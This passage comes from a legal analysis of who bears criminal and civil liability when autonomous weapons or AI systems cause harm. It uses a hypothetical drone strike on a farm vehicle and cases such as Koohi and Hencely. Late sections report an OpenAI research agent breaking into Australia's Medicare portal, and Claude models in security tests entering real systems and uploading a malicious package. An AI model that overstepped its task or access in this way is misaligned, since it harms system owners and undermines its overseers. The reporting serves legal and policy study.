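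An operator who did look could face a stronger criminal case. Suppose the operator saw the drone turn toward a tractor on the live video, recognised the tractor, had a working stop control and did nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* introduces Bo's research on a similar case, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks heads for a bus full of civilians. The Rome Statute's general principles include no general rule on liability for failing to act, only a special one for superiors. A prosecutor would therefore probably have to argue that someone who launches a weapon and knowingly lets it finish an attack on civilians has directed that attack.

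Under Article 33, an order to let the drones continue would be a defence only if the operator had a legal duty to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

### The commander's direct liability

Article 25 covers anyone who orders a crime that is then committed or attempted. The brigade's commander ordered an attack on tanks, which is lawful in itself. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that people who deploy an autonomous weapon are directly liable for its unlawful attacks only if they intended to use it to commit a crime, such as killing civilians.

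The operators' innocence would not protect a commander who had the required state of mind. Article 25 also covers committing a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". If the commander wanted farmers dead and told unsuspecting operators that the valley contained only tanks, the commander could be guilty even if the operators were not.

### Why a drone is not a subordinate

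Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It punishes a failure to act, so the prosecutor need not show that the commander ordered anything. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) divides the doctrine into three elements, namely a relationship between superior and subordinate, knowledge, and a failure to act. Article 28 sets out the conditions for a military commander in more detail:

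- the commander had effective command or authority over certain forces, and control of them
- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for prosecution
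- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Civilian superiors, such as the head of a drone company, can be held criminally responsible only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, not merely because they "should have known."

Some lawyers would apply these conditions to the weapon itself. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) defend a version of this view in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. According to Spadaro's summary, they argue that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it, or limit its targets, area and time of operation, much as a commander can with soldiers.

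Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon. Being able to withdraw a howitzer does not make it an officer's subordinate. ICC judges have listed the power to promote and discipline people among the signs of effective control, and neither makes sense for a drone. A commander also cannot threaten a drone with punishment or hand it over to a prosecutor. Under Article 28, commanders are expected to be able to do such things when prevention fails.

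Even if a drone were a subordinate, it could not commit a crime, because it cannot form the required state of mind. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the subordinate need only commit the prohibited act. They rely on cases in which a soldier has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, but the commander can still, on one view of the law, be guilty of failing to prevent the act.

Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptional, while machines can never form a guilty mind. This view also fits the text of the Statute better. Article 28 refers to "crimes" rather than harmful acts, and Article 22 requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

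Command responsibility also does not apply if the human operators lacked the required state of mind, because then they committed no crime either. The "should have known" standard in Article 28 concerns crimes by human subordinates, such as soldiers murdering farmers. A commander who should have known that drones would mistake tractors for tanks is therefore not guilty under that article unless a human subordinate committed a crime.

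Tan, writing in Just Security, finds it unclear whether command responsibility could apply to the commander who approved the attack on the scattered formation. On Spadaro's account, it could not apply merely because of what the drones did, but it could if an operator knowingly let a drone kill the farmer and the commander should have known this was happening.

The doctrine can also matter more after the first accident. Spadaro argues that the first malfunction may involve no crime, but it puts both operator and commander on notice. If the operators keep using the faulty drones with the state of mind that a war crime requires, the commander may be guilty of failing to prevent it. The commander might have to ground the drones until someone reprograms them.

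### The developer's distance from the attack

A developer supplies the means for an attack, which Article 25 expressly lists as a form of aiding a crime. But the developer must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A company that wants to make money, and would prefer that its drones hit only tanks, has no such purpose. The developer also cannot be an accomplice unless the operators or the commander committed or attempted a war crime.

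The Statute has a less demanding rule for contributions to a group that shares a criminal purpose. The contributor must act intentionally but only needs to know that the group intends to commit the crime. This rule could apply to a company that kept updating drones for an army it knew was hunting civilians, but the brigade had no criminal plan.

A prosecutor could also try to show that an engineer committed the crime directly. One obstacle is that the engineer may have trained the detector years before the war. Spadaro notes that a prosecutor must establish a connection to the armed conflict and a causal link between the engineer's work and the crime. An engineer who updates the target profile during the fighting is easier to connect to the attack than one who labelled training images in peacetime.

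Another obstacle is that the people who build a system may not know both how it can fail and where it will be used. The engineer may know that the software confuses tractors with tanks but not that a brigade will use it over farms. The person who labelled the images may know neither. Crootof concludes in *War Torts* (2016) that programmers, designers and manufacturers can be directly liable only to the extent that they wilfully contributed to the crime. Human Rights Watch adds that operators and programmers may try to blame each other, which makes even an intentional crime hard to prove.

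### Three variations on the swarm

Suppose the commander let the drones attack every vehicle their software flagged in the area with 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles, where about half the detections are wrong. The operators did not know the error rate and did not see the farm vehicle in time to save it. The table gives the likely results for war crimes only.

| | Operators | Commander | Developer |
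|---|---|---|---|
| The commander knew the error rate | Not guilty | Probably guilty where recklessness is enough; doubtful under the Rome Statute | Not guilty, since the developer disclosed the rate |
| The commander should have known it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, if the developer disclosed the rate |
| The developer misled the commander | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not an accomplice; guilty as a perpetrator only with proof of intent |

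If the commander knew the error rate, Article 30 raises a question about probability. The software wrongly flags 1% of vehicles that are not tanks, so any particular farmer will probably be safe. But if its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that it flags none of the 990 is

0.99⁹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

A commander who understood these numbers would be virtually certain that the software would flag some vehicle that wasn't a tank, without knowing which one. On a road with only 10 other vehicles, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 10%, which is a serious risk but far from virtual certainty. A commander using the same software could therefore meet the ICC's standard in one place and not in another.

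A conviction at the ICC would still be doubtful. Bo cites a 2008 ICC decision for the rule that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent. The commander could argue that the attack was directed at tanks and that hitting farmers was an unwanted result. The prosecutor might instead charge the separate crime of launching an attack knowing that it would be disproportionate. That charge would depend on how many of the roughly ten mistaken targets had civilians in or near them, and on how much destroying the tanks mattered.

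The tribunal's standard in the Galić case fits the commander's conduct better. The commander knew about a large risk to civilians and accepted it, although someone could have checked each detection first. The defence might reply that Galić's case concerned snipers and artillery, while no one in the brigade chose a civilian target. But a commander can be reckless about harming civilians without choosing a particular victim.

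In the second variation, a report giving the error rate lay unread on the commander's desk. Failing to read it was negligent, but negligence satisfies neither Article 30 nor the tribunal's reading of "wilfully". The prosecutor can't rely on Article 28 either, because the operators committed no crime that the commander should have known about. The commander's own army could still impose discipline, and national law might punish the carelessness. A commander who suspected what the report said and avoided reading it for that reason would be much closer to recklessness.

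In the third variation, the developer falsely reported that the software wrongly flags one vehicle in 100,000. Based on that report, the commander would expect only about a 1% chance that the software would wrongly flag any vehicle in the area. A commander who relied on the report made an honest mistake of fact, unless they had reason to distrust it.

The developer probably lied to win a contract, not to kill farmers. But if the developer also knew that the brigade would use the drones over farmland without checking detections, it may have been virtually certain that the drones would attack vehicles that were not tanks. A prosecutor could argue that the developer committed the crime through the commander it had deceived. This would be a bold use of Article 25, and the argument would fail if the crime requires direct intent. Fraud or manslaughter charges in a national court look more promising.

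### The accountability gap that Human Rights Watch described

*Mind the Gap*, published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that nobody may be criminally responsible when a fully autonomous weapon attacks unlawfully. The weapon cannot have a guilty mind or understand punishment. The people who deployed it usually did not intend the attack and may not have been able to foresee it.

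*Mind the Gap* argues that command responsibility does not fill the gap in criminal responsibility, because the weapon commits no crime and cannot be punished. The commander may not know what the weapon is about to do, may be unable to prevent an attack if it acts too fast, and may lose effective control when communications fail. The paper also predicts that judges with little technical knowledge would hesitate to question a commander who called the weapon's behaviour unforeseeable.

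The argument depends partly on a comparison with human soldiers. When a soldier commits a crime that the commander had no reason to expect, the soldier can still go to prison. When an autonomous weapon carries out the same act, it may be that neither the weapon nor the commander is liable. The weapon could repeat the act until someone had enough warning to have a duty to stop it.

*Mind the Gap* asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. It usually should for drones running the same software, because identical copies share weaknesses. One drone's attack on a tractor is therefore better evidence about the next drone than one soldier's crime is about another soldier. If courts accepted this, they would shorten the period in which no one is accountable, at least where armies reported their accidents to each other's units.

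Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban these weapons and was still calling for a treaty in November 2026 (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*). If Russia's V2U works as Ukrainian intelligence describes, the gap in criminal responsibility is no longer only a prediction about future weapons, but it is unclear how often that gap would let people escape punishment.

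### Culpable deployment and ordinary accidents

One reply to Human Rights Watch is that the decision to use an unpredictable weapon can itself be culpable. On this view, a commander who knows that a drone will probably hit some tractor can be culpable without foreseeing which one. Human Rights Watch partly allows for this, since it says that liability would depend on whether the decision to deploy amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what state of mind is enough for criminal liability.

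Under a recklessness standard, launching a weapon without knowing what it will do can count against the commander, because the uncertainty was a good reason not to launch it. Under a standard of virtual certainty, the same ignorance helps the defence, because the commander cannot have been sure that civilians would die. A commander with precise figures showing ten likely mistakes is therefore easier to convict at the ICC than one who knew only that the weapon was erratic.

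Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, finds that criminal responsibility may be hard to establish even for people who want to commit a crime. A commander might release a self-learning weapon in the hope that it will kill wounded soldiers, without being able to predict whether it will. The commander means to cause the deaths, which is one form of intent under Article 30 of the Rome Statute. But the article also requires knowledge, and it could be difficult to prove that the commander knew the deaths would occur.

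In another reply, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that many accidents in war are nobody's crime, with or without autonomous weapons. In an example that Bo quotes, a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" is not a war criminal even if the vehicle turns out to be a tractor. Similarly, a person who fires a normally reliable missile is not a criminal if it malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller concludes that a responsibility gap caused by autonomous weapons should trouble us only if it is larger than the gap when armies use only human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks the weapons will misidentify fewer targets.

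Heller's reply exposes a weakness in Human Rights Watch's comparison. A soldier who murders a farmer intends to kill a civilian, but a drone that misclassifies a tractor does not. The closest human equivalent is a soldier who makes an honest mistake, and that soldier is not criminally liable either. In the variation where the developer misled the commander, if pilots had replaced the drones and relied on the same false detections, they would not obviously have been guilty of a crime.

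Bo replies that the people and software Heller compares are hard to separate, because armies increasingly use them together and each influences the other's mistakes. There are few statistics on how often people select the wrong target, so nobody can say reliably whether the weapons do better. States also haven't agreed on how accurate a weapon has to be. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate, or whether it would take 70%. The brigade's drones, at 51%, would be a difficult case for a court.

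Bo also doubts that the existing gap is inevitable. Citing work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, Bo describes how the people behind a strike can each blame someone else. The analyst thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the intelligence was sound. Calling the result a mistake can hide repeated failures in how an army selects targets. That possibility is a good reason to investigate accidents thoroughly, but it does not show that any one person involved had a criminal state of mind.

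The brigade's case partly supports both sides. Heller is right that an honestly misled commander should not go to prison just because the weapon was autonomous. But if the commander knew that half the detections would be wrong, calling the death an accident would ignore the decision that made it likely.

### Proposals for recklessness and negligence offences

*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), an earlier article by Bo, favours reading the ICC's crime of attacking civilians to include recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing that a result may occur and accepting it. This reading would better capture the guilt of a person who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians.

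Even these lower standards would not often lead to convictions, according to Bo. Working with a machine changes what people perceive and understand, so they may not recognise the risk they are taking. Bo expects the law to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to risks that people could foresee and understand.

Judges may not be free to read recklessness into a crime defined by the word "intentionally", because Article 22 of the Statute requires them to interpret ambiguities to the benefit of the accused. Amending the Statute would be more honest, though it would require agreement among states. It would also give commanders fair warning, which a new interpretation after an attack would not.

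A recklessness offence also gives commanders an incentive to stay ignorant, because it punishes those who read the tester's report and may spare those who never ask for one. A negligence offence would remove that incentive. It could apply to a commander who sent drones over farmland without asking how often they mistake other vehicles for tanks. Commanders can reasonably be expected to ask that question, and Spadaro argues that the duty to take constant care of civilians already implies that they must understand their weapons.

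Spadaro opposes extending command responsibility to cases in which no human subordinate committed a crime, because this could make anyone nominally in control of a weapon liable for whatever it did, contrary to the principle of no punishment without guilt. Spadaro also quotes Crootof's view that it would be unjust to convict commanders for actions they could neither predict nor punish. These objections are strong against automatic liability for every accident, but weaker against an offence limited to commanders who failed to take a specific and reasonable precaution.

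Gless, Silverman and Weigend propose a similar limit for civilian robots in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016). They note that anyone who lets a self-teaching robot interact with people can foresee that it might get out of control, and that this alone may make them negligent. Because many robots benefit society, they would convict operators only if they failed to take reasonable measures to control the risk. Their argument applies only partly to weapons, since the farmer a drone puts at risk may receive none of its benefits.

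The Asser Institute's *In or out of control* reports Bo's concern that overemphasizing criminal punishment could hold back technology that might save lives on roads or the battlefield. Bo suggests civil or state liability is often more relevant. For the farm driver's death, a narrow recklessness offence still seems justified, because it would apply only to someone who knowingly accepted an unreasonable risk. A negligence offence is harder to defend at the ICC, which deals with the gravest international crimes, than in a military court that can impose a lesser penalty.

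### Prosecutions so far

According to Bo, no one had been prosecuted as of May 2025 for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. This is weak evidence about whether the law could support a conviction, because prosecutions for unlawful attacks are rare even when people use ordinary weapons.

A civilian case suggests that prosecutors might charge the person supervising an autonomous system rather than the company that programmed it. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was allegedly streaming television. US investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber, as Bo recounts in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*. The driver was later charged with negligent manslaughter, but prosecutors did not consider Uber criminally liable.

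Bo sees a similar pattern in aviation, where pilots continued to take the blame for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying. The brigade's operators would be easy for investigators to find because they launched the drones. But they would have depended on their commander and the people who wrote the test report to tell them about the tractors.

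## Assigning liability to states and companies

The farm driver's family may have a claim to compensation even if nobody in the brigade committed a crime. Rethinking SLIC, a legal blog, points out that state responsibility and tort law (the civil law of wrongful harm) do not require the guilty mind that a criminal conviction does. The family would therefore have less to prove, but there might be no court that could hear its claim.

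### Attribution, breach and reparation

Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state must make full reparation for injury caused by conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

Attribution is usually simple for armed forces. What soldiers do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobeyed orders. Soldiers launched the drones over farmland, so the launch is the state's conduct even if the software, rather than a soldier, then chose the farm vehicle. Attribution is harder if a private company flies the drones, because the state is then responsible for the company's conduct mainly if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

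Breach is harder to establish, because the law of war does not prohibit every attack that kills a civilian. The rules on state responsibility add no general requirement of intent or negligence, but a specific obligation may include its own standard. For instance, the duty to verify targets requires only feasible checks.

Sending the drones without a check was probably a breach if the brigade's commander knew that half the detections would be wrong, or had received the report with the error rate but not read it. In the second case, the commander would not be convicted of a war crime, but the state would still owe reparation. If the developer lied about the error rate and the army's own testers could not reasonably have found out, there may have been no breach. The developer's fraud isn't normally attributable to the state it defrauded.

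Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as a formal apology. When someone has died, only compensation and satisfaction are possible.

### Why victims seldom collect

Under the traditional rules, the claim belongs to the driver's government, not to the family. That government may decline to pursue it, trade it away in a peace settlement or keep any compensation it receives. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

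The family could try its own country's courts, but a foreign state is usually immune there for what its armed forces do in war. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts, even though Germany did not deny the crimes.

The attacking state's courts may also refuse to hear the family's claim. The United States allows people to sue it for many torts under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but it keeps its immunity from claims over its forces' combatant activities in wartime and from claims that arise in a foreign country. If the brigade were American, either exception could defeat the family's suit.

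Secrecy is another problem, because the army or the developer holds all the records that would show what went wrong. The American government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep military information out of court.

### The Vincennes and Koohi v. United States

The families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 met several of these obstacles. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the events of 3 July 1988 in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, entered Iranian waters and fired on gunboats. Minutes later, Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from a joint civilian-military airport. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

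Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence and several companies for defects in the design of Aegis. A related suit, *Nejad v. United States*, named 12 defence contractors. The judges first rejected the argument that courts cannot review military operations. They noted that the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's seizure of two Spanish fishing boats in an earlier war, and that awarding damages interferes less with the government than ordering it to act differently.

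The government was nevertheless immune from the claim. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the Ninth Circuit held that significant armed conflict was enough to make it a "time of war". The judges wrote that the wartime exception applied however the mistake came about, "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". By that reasoning, the exception would also apply if a drone misclassified a tractor.

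Companies have no sovereign immunity, so the judges dismissed the claims against the makers of Aegis on another ground. They held that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to "those against whom force is directed" in an authorised military action. A successful suit against a manufacturer would create the duty that Congress meant to exclude. Federal law therefore preempted (displaced) the claims.

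Even if the case had gone to trial, the families might have struggled to win against the companies. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had identified the aircraft correctly, so the families would have had to show that something in the system's design, such as a confusing display, misled the crew.

No court found anyone liable for the 290 deaths. The US military's investigation concluded that the accident "was not the result of culpable conduct onboard Vincennes", as Snopes quotes it. A Ninth Circuit judge noted that the United States had paid passengers' estates while taking care not to acknowledge wrongdoing. Iran also took the United States to the ICJ in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, before any judgment on the merits. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 each. The victims' families waited nearly eight years for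 this settlement, even though they had a government willing to bring their claim and a court where it could do so.

### Crootof's war torts

Rebecca Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts* proposes making state liability a regular response to accidents with autonomous weapons. States would be responsible for a category of "war torts", defined as serious violations of the law of war. The proposal is meant for cases in which nobody can be convicted, for example after a weapon sinks a cruise ship. Crootof doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons would succeed and thinks it might even do harm. She compares the development of war torts with the way modern tort law grew out of the Industrial Revolution.

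A state already owes reparation for such violations, so the proposal would add little unless it also gave victims somewhere to bring a claim. It would not help the driver's family if the developer had deceived the army, since the army may then have committed no violation. Crootof addresses that gap in a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*. Crootof observes that nobody is liable for unintended, lawful harm, however many civilians suffer it, and proposes that states pay for lawful as well as unlawful harm. The family would then mainly have to show that the attack killed a civilian.

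The Ninth Circuit gave three reasons in *Koohi* for keeping tort law out of combat, and all three can be raised against Crootof's scheme. The first is that liability makes people cautious, and Congress did not want sailors to worry about lawsuits during battle. But under Crootof's scheme the state pays, not the sailor. Most of the extra caution would come earlier, when officials decide whether to test a detector on tractors or hire more people to check its detections.

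The second reason is that war harms so many innocent people that it makes little sense to compensate only the few harmed by negligence. This counts against the 2016 version more than the 2022 version, which does not depend on negligence. But it also shows how expensive the 2022 version could be. A government might accept liability for one farm driver but not for every civilian its forces kill in a long war.

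The third reason, that few Americans would want to punish their own troops for such mistakes, hardly applies to a payment from the treasury.

Another worry is that armies could treat compensation as a licence to kill. Suppose four of the brigade's ten mistaken targets each have one person inside, and the state pays $250,000 for each death. The bill is $1 million, which a rich army might consider a bargain for destroying ten tanks. Compensation would therefore have to supplement the existing prohibitions, not replace them. But states usually pay nothing today, which gives the army even less reason to check its targets.

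The most serious obstacle is that states would have to agree. Those that expect to pay most have the most reason to refuse, and the parties to the CCW could not even agree to negotiate a protocol on the weapons. A scheme limited to autonomous weapons and to harm that the paying state's own records confirm seems more achievable than a general one, but it would not cover deaths that the state failed to record.

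### The government contractor defence

When the state is immune, the company that built the weapon is the obvious next defendant. American suppliers have relied on a defence from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. In that case, as the Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) recounts, a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract had required it to open outward.

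The manufacturer could not have followed both the contract and the rule that the father proposed. The government cannot be sued for choosing a helicopter design, and a suit against the company would have attacked the same choice indirectly. The court therefore held that federal law preempts a design-defect claim if three conditions are met:

- the government approved precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
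- the supplier warned the government about the dangers they entailed.

The defence is generally unavailable when the specifications do not mention the feature that caused the harm. In the court's example, a contract for an air conditioner sets only the cooling capacity, so the manufacturer can meet it and also include a safety feature that state law requires.

A contract for the brigade's drones might require them to detect 95% of tanks and not mention tractors. This is much more like specifying an air conditioner's cooling capacity than approving the design of the helicopter's hatch. Armies can specify how well a trained detector must perform but not how it recognises a tank, so *Boyle* may often protect makers of AI weapons less than it protected the helicopter's manufacturer. The defence would be strong if the developer reported that the software mistakes one tractor in five for a tank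 and the government approved it anyway. If the developer hid that figure, the defence would fail the third condition, which requires warning the government of known dangers.

### What Hencely v. Fluor changes

The *Boyle* defence protects the government's choice of design. After *Koohi*, some courts gave contractors a second, broader protection based on the combatant activities exception, but the Supreme Court narrowed that protection in April 2026.

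Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a subcontractor of the Fluor Corporation at the American base at Bagram in Afghanistan. In November 2016 he blew himself up there, killing 5 people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered permanent brain injuries. The Army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor, whose staff had let Nayeb borrow tools he used to build the bomb. On the day of the attack, nobody supervised him for nearly an hour.

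The lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the exception protects the government's own decisions, and the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. At most, federal law could displace a claim if the contractor's action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". The ruling lets Hencely pursue his claim in court, where he must still prove that Fluor was negligent and that its negligence caused the injuries.

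Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that a jury would be judging military policy, because Fluor planned to blame the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base. The government might have to invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep sensitive documents out of the trial. Alito also noted that Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army shared the fault, since the Army is immune. A drone maker could face the same problem if its software and a careless commander together caused a death.

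The ruling also overrides tests used by other appeals courts, including the D.C. and Third Circuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Congress could restore the broader protection by statute, as it has done for contractors in atomic weapons testing. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are likely to reconsider their prices. If they charge more to cover lawsuits, the government will still pay for some of the harm.

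The majority opinion in *Hencely* does not mention *Koohi*, so it is unclear how much of *Koohi* survives. A court could distinguish the two cases, since Hencely was an American soldier wounded by an enemy, while Flight 655 was the target of American missiles. The farm driver was also a target, though by mistake. But the driver's family could argue that the military decided to attack tanks and never decided to use software with a hidden tendency to attack tractors. That argument is stronger after *Hencely*, at least against a developer that broke its contract or concealed its test results. It is weak against a developer that disclosed everything, because the military chose to use the software anyway.

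### Civilian products in the EU and California

A person injured by a civilian robot has a much better chance of compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

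A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider whether the product keeps learning after it is sold. They can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or a causal link, provided the claimant has shown that it is likely.

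The manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. It usually cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if a software update under its control caused the defect. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data.

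Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law creates no new right to sue, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

AB 316 rules out the officer's argument that the drone was autonomous and must answer for itself. It still allows the argument that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. The EU directive limits that second argument too, because a claimant need not show that the manufacturer should have foreseen the accident.

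Suppose a robot lawnmower fails to recognise a sleeping child and cuts the child's foot. In the EU, the family could argue that people are entitled to expect a mower to stop for a child, and the family would not have to identify the engineer who made the mistake. In California, AB 316 would prevent the manufacturer from arguing in its defence that the mower caused the harm autonomously, but the family would still need an ordinary legal claim, such as negligence or strict liability under the state's older rule for defective products. Whether that rule covers software sold on its own is less settled.

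| Who claims, and against whom | What they must still prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's government, against the attacking state | That the conduct was the state's and breached an obligation | Finding a court that both states accept |
| The driver's family, against the United States | That the case falls outside the exceptions to the Tort Claims Act, then negligence and causation | Immunity for combat and for claims arising abroad |
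| The driver's family, against an American developer | A duty of care, negligence or a defect, and causation | *Boyle*, and whatever remains of *Koohi* |
| A person injured in the EU, against a manufacturer | Defect, damage and causation | The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| A person injured in California, against those who developed or used the AI | Every element of an ordinary tort claim | Disputes over foreseeability and causation |

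### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released in parliament.

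OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the company's past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for nearly 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

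In the email, OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company later apologised and promised an Australian task force. A company that apologises accepts a kind of responsibility without conceding a legal claim. In New South Wales, for example, an apology generally does not count as an admission of fault in a civil case.

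Australia would have trouble using the apology to obtain damages. The EU directive would not help even if the breach had happened in Europe, because it covers individuals, not government agencies, and the agent copied data but has not been reported to have destroyed any. The United States is not responsible under international law merely because OpenAI is an American company.

If Australia sued in California and the court applied Californian law, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agent acted by itself. Australia would still have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty and was careless. It would also have to show a loss that the law compensates, and the cost of investigating a breach may not qualify in a negligence case.

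OpenAI could argue that nobody expects a request for research on medical spending to end in a break-in. The strength of that argument depends on what OpenAI knew about its agents in June. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that another OpenAI agent broke into the technology company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat. Each incident like this makes the next one easier to foresee. OpenAI could not claim permission as a security researcher, because the Services Australia policy on reporting vulnerabilities bars outsiders from testing the agency's systems or trying to access them.

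Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data is difficult to prosecute here because it requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI has said that the incident was unintentional. A government review therefore recommended considering options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. This model cannot be copied directly, because an AI agent cannot commit the underlying crime, which is also why command responsibility fails for drones. The new offence would have to be for failing to prevent the break-in itself, rather than a crime by the agent.

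The review also recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. A 72-hour limit that began when a company discovered a breach would have removed most of the 29-day delay, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI looked. Such a rule could give companies a reason not to look, unless they were also required to monitor their agents.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new legal duty. A dedicated AI safety law is due in 2027, and ministers plan a regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Up to early December, there were no public reports of a charge, fine or lawsuit against OpenAI over the breach.

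### The Claude models in real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, the company said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

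The word "recklessly" has no legal effect when it describes a model. A company that suffered a break-in would have to show that people were careless, and the misconfiguration is good initial evidence of that. Anyone who tells a model to break into computers can foresee that it may break into whatever it can reach, so cutting off its internet access is an obvious precaution. That makes foreseeability easier to prove than in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's agent was supposed to be doing research. The company would still need to prove a loss, such as the cost of restoring damaged systems.

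In October, after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had disclosed the incidents, but its reports describe no court judgment or fine. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later precaution like this to prove that the company had been negligent, because that would discourage companies from fixing problems. A claimant suing a different developer could more easily use Anthropic's decision as evidence that the precaution was feasible.

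## Judging blame when no person intended or foresaw the harm

Suppose the developer of the brigade's drones reported, truthfully this time, that the software wrongly flags one vehicle in 100,000. The commander read the report and accepted a chance of about 1% that the drones would attack a vehicle that wasn't a tank. The operators followed their training. The software nevertheless flagged the farm vehicle, and a drone destroyed it and killed its driver.

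In this honest-report case, nobody lied, skipped a required check or ignored a warning. A court might still order someone to pay, but that alone would not mean the person was to blame. Much of the philosophical debate about such cases goes back to two papers, one about machines that learn and one about autonomous weapons.

### Matthias on machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself, using stored pictures of ground it found easy or hard to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, no command from the technician caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle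 acted on experience it gained on Mars.

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

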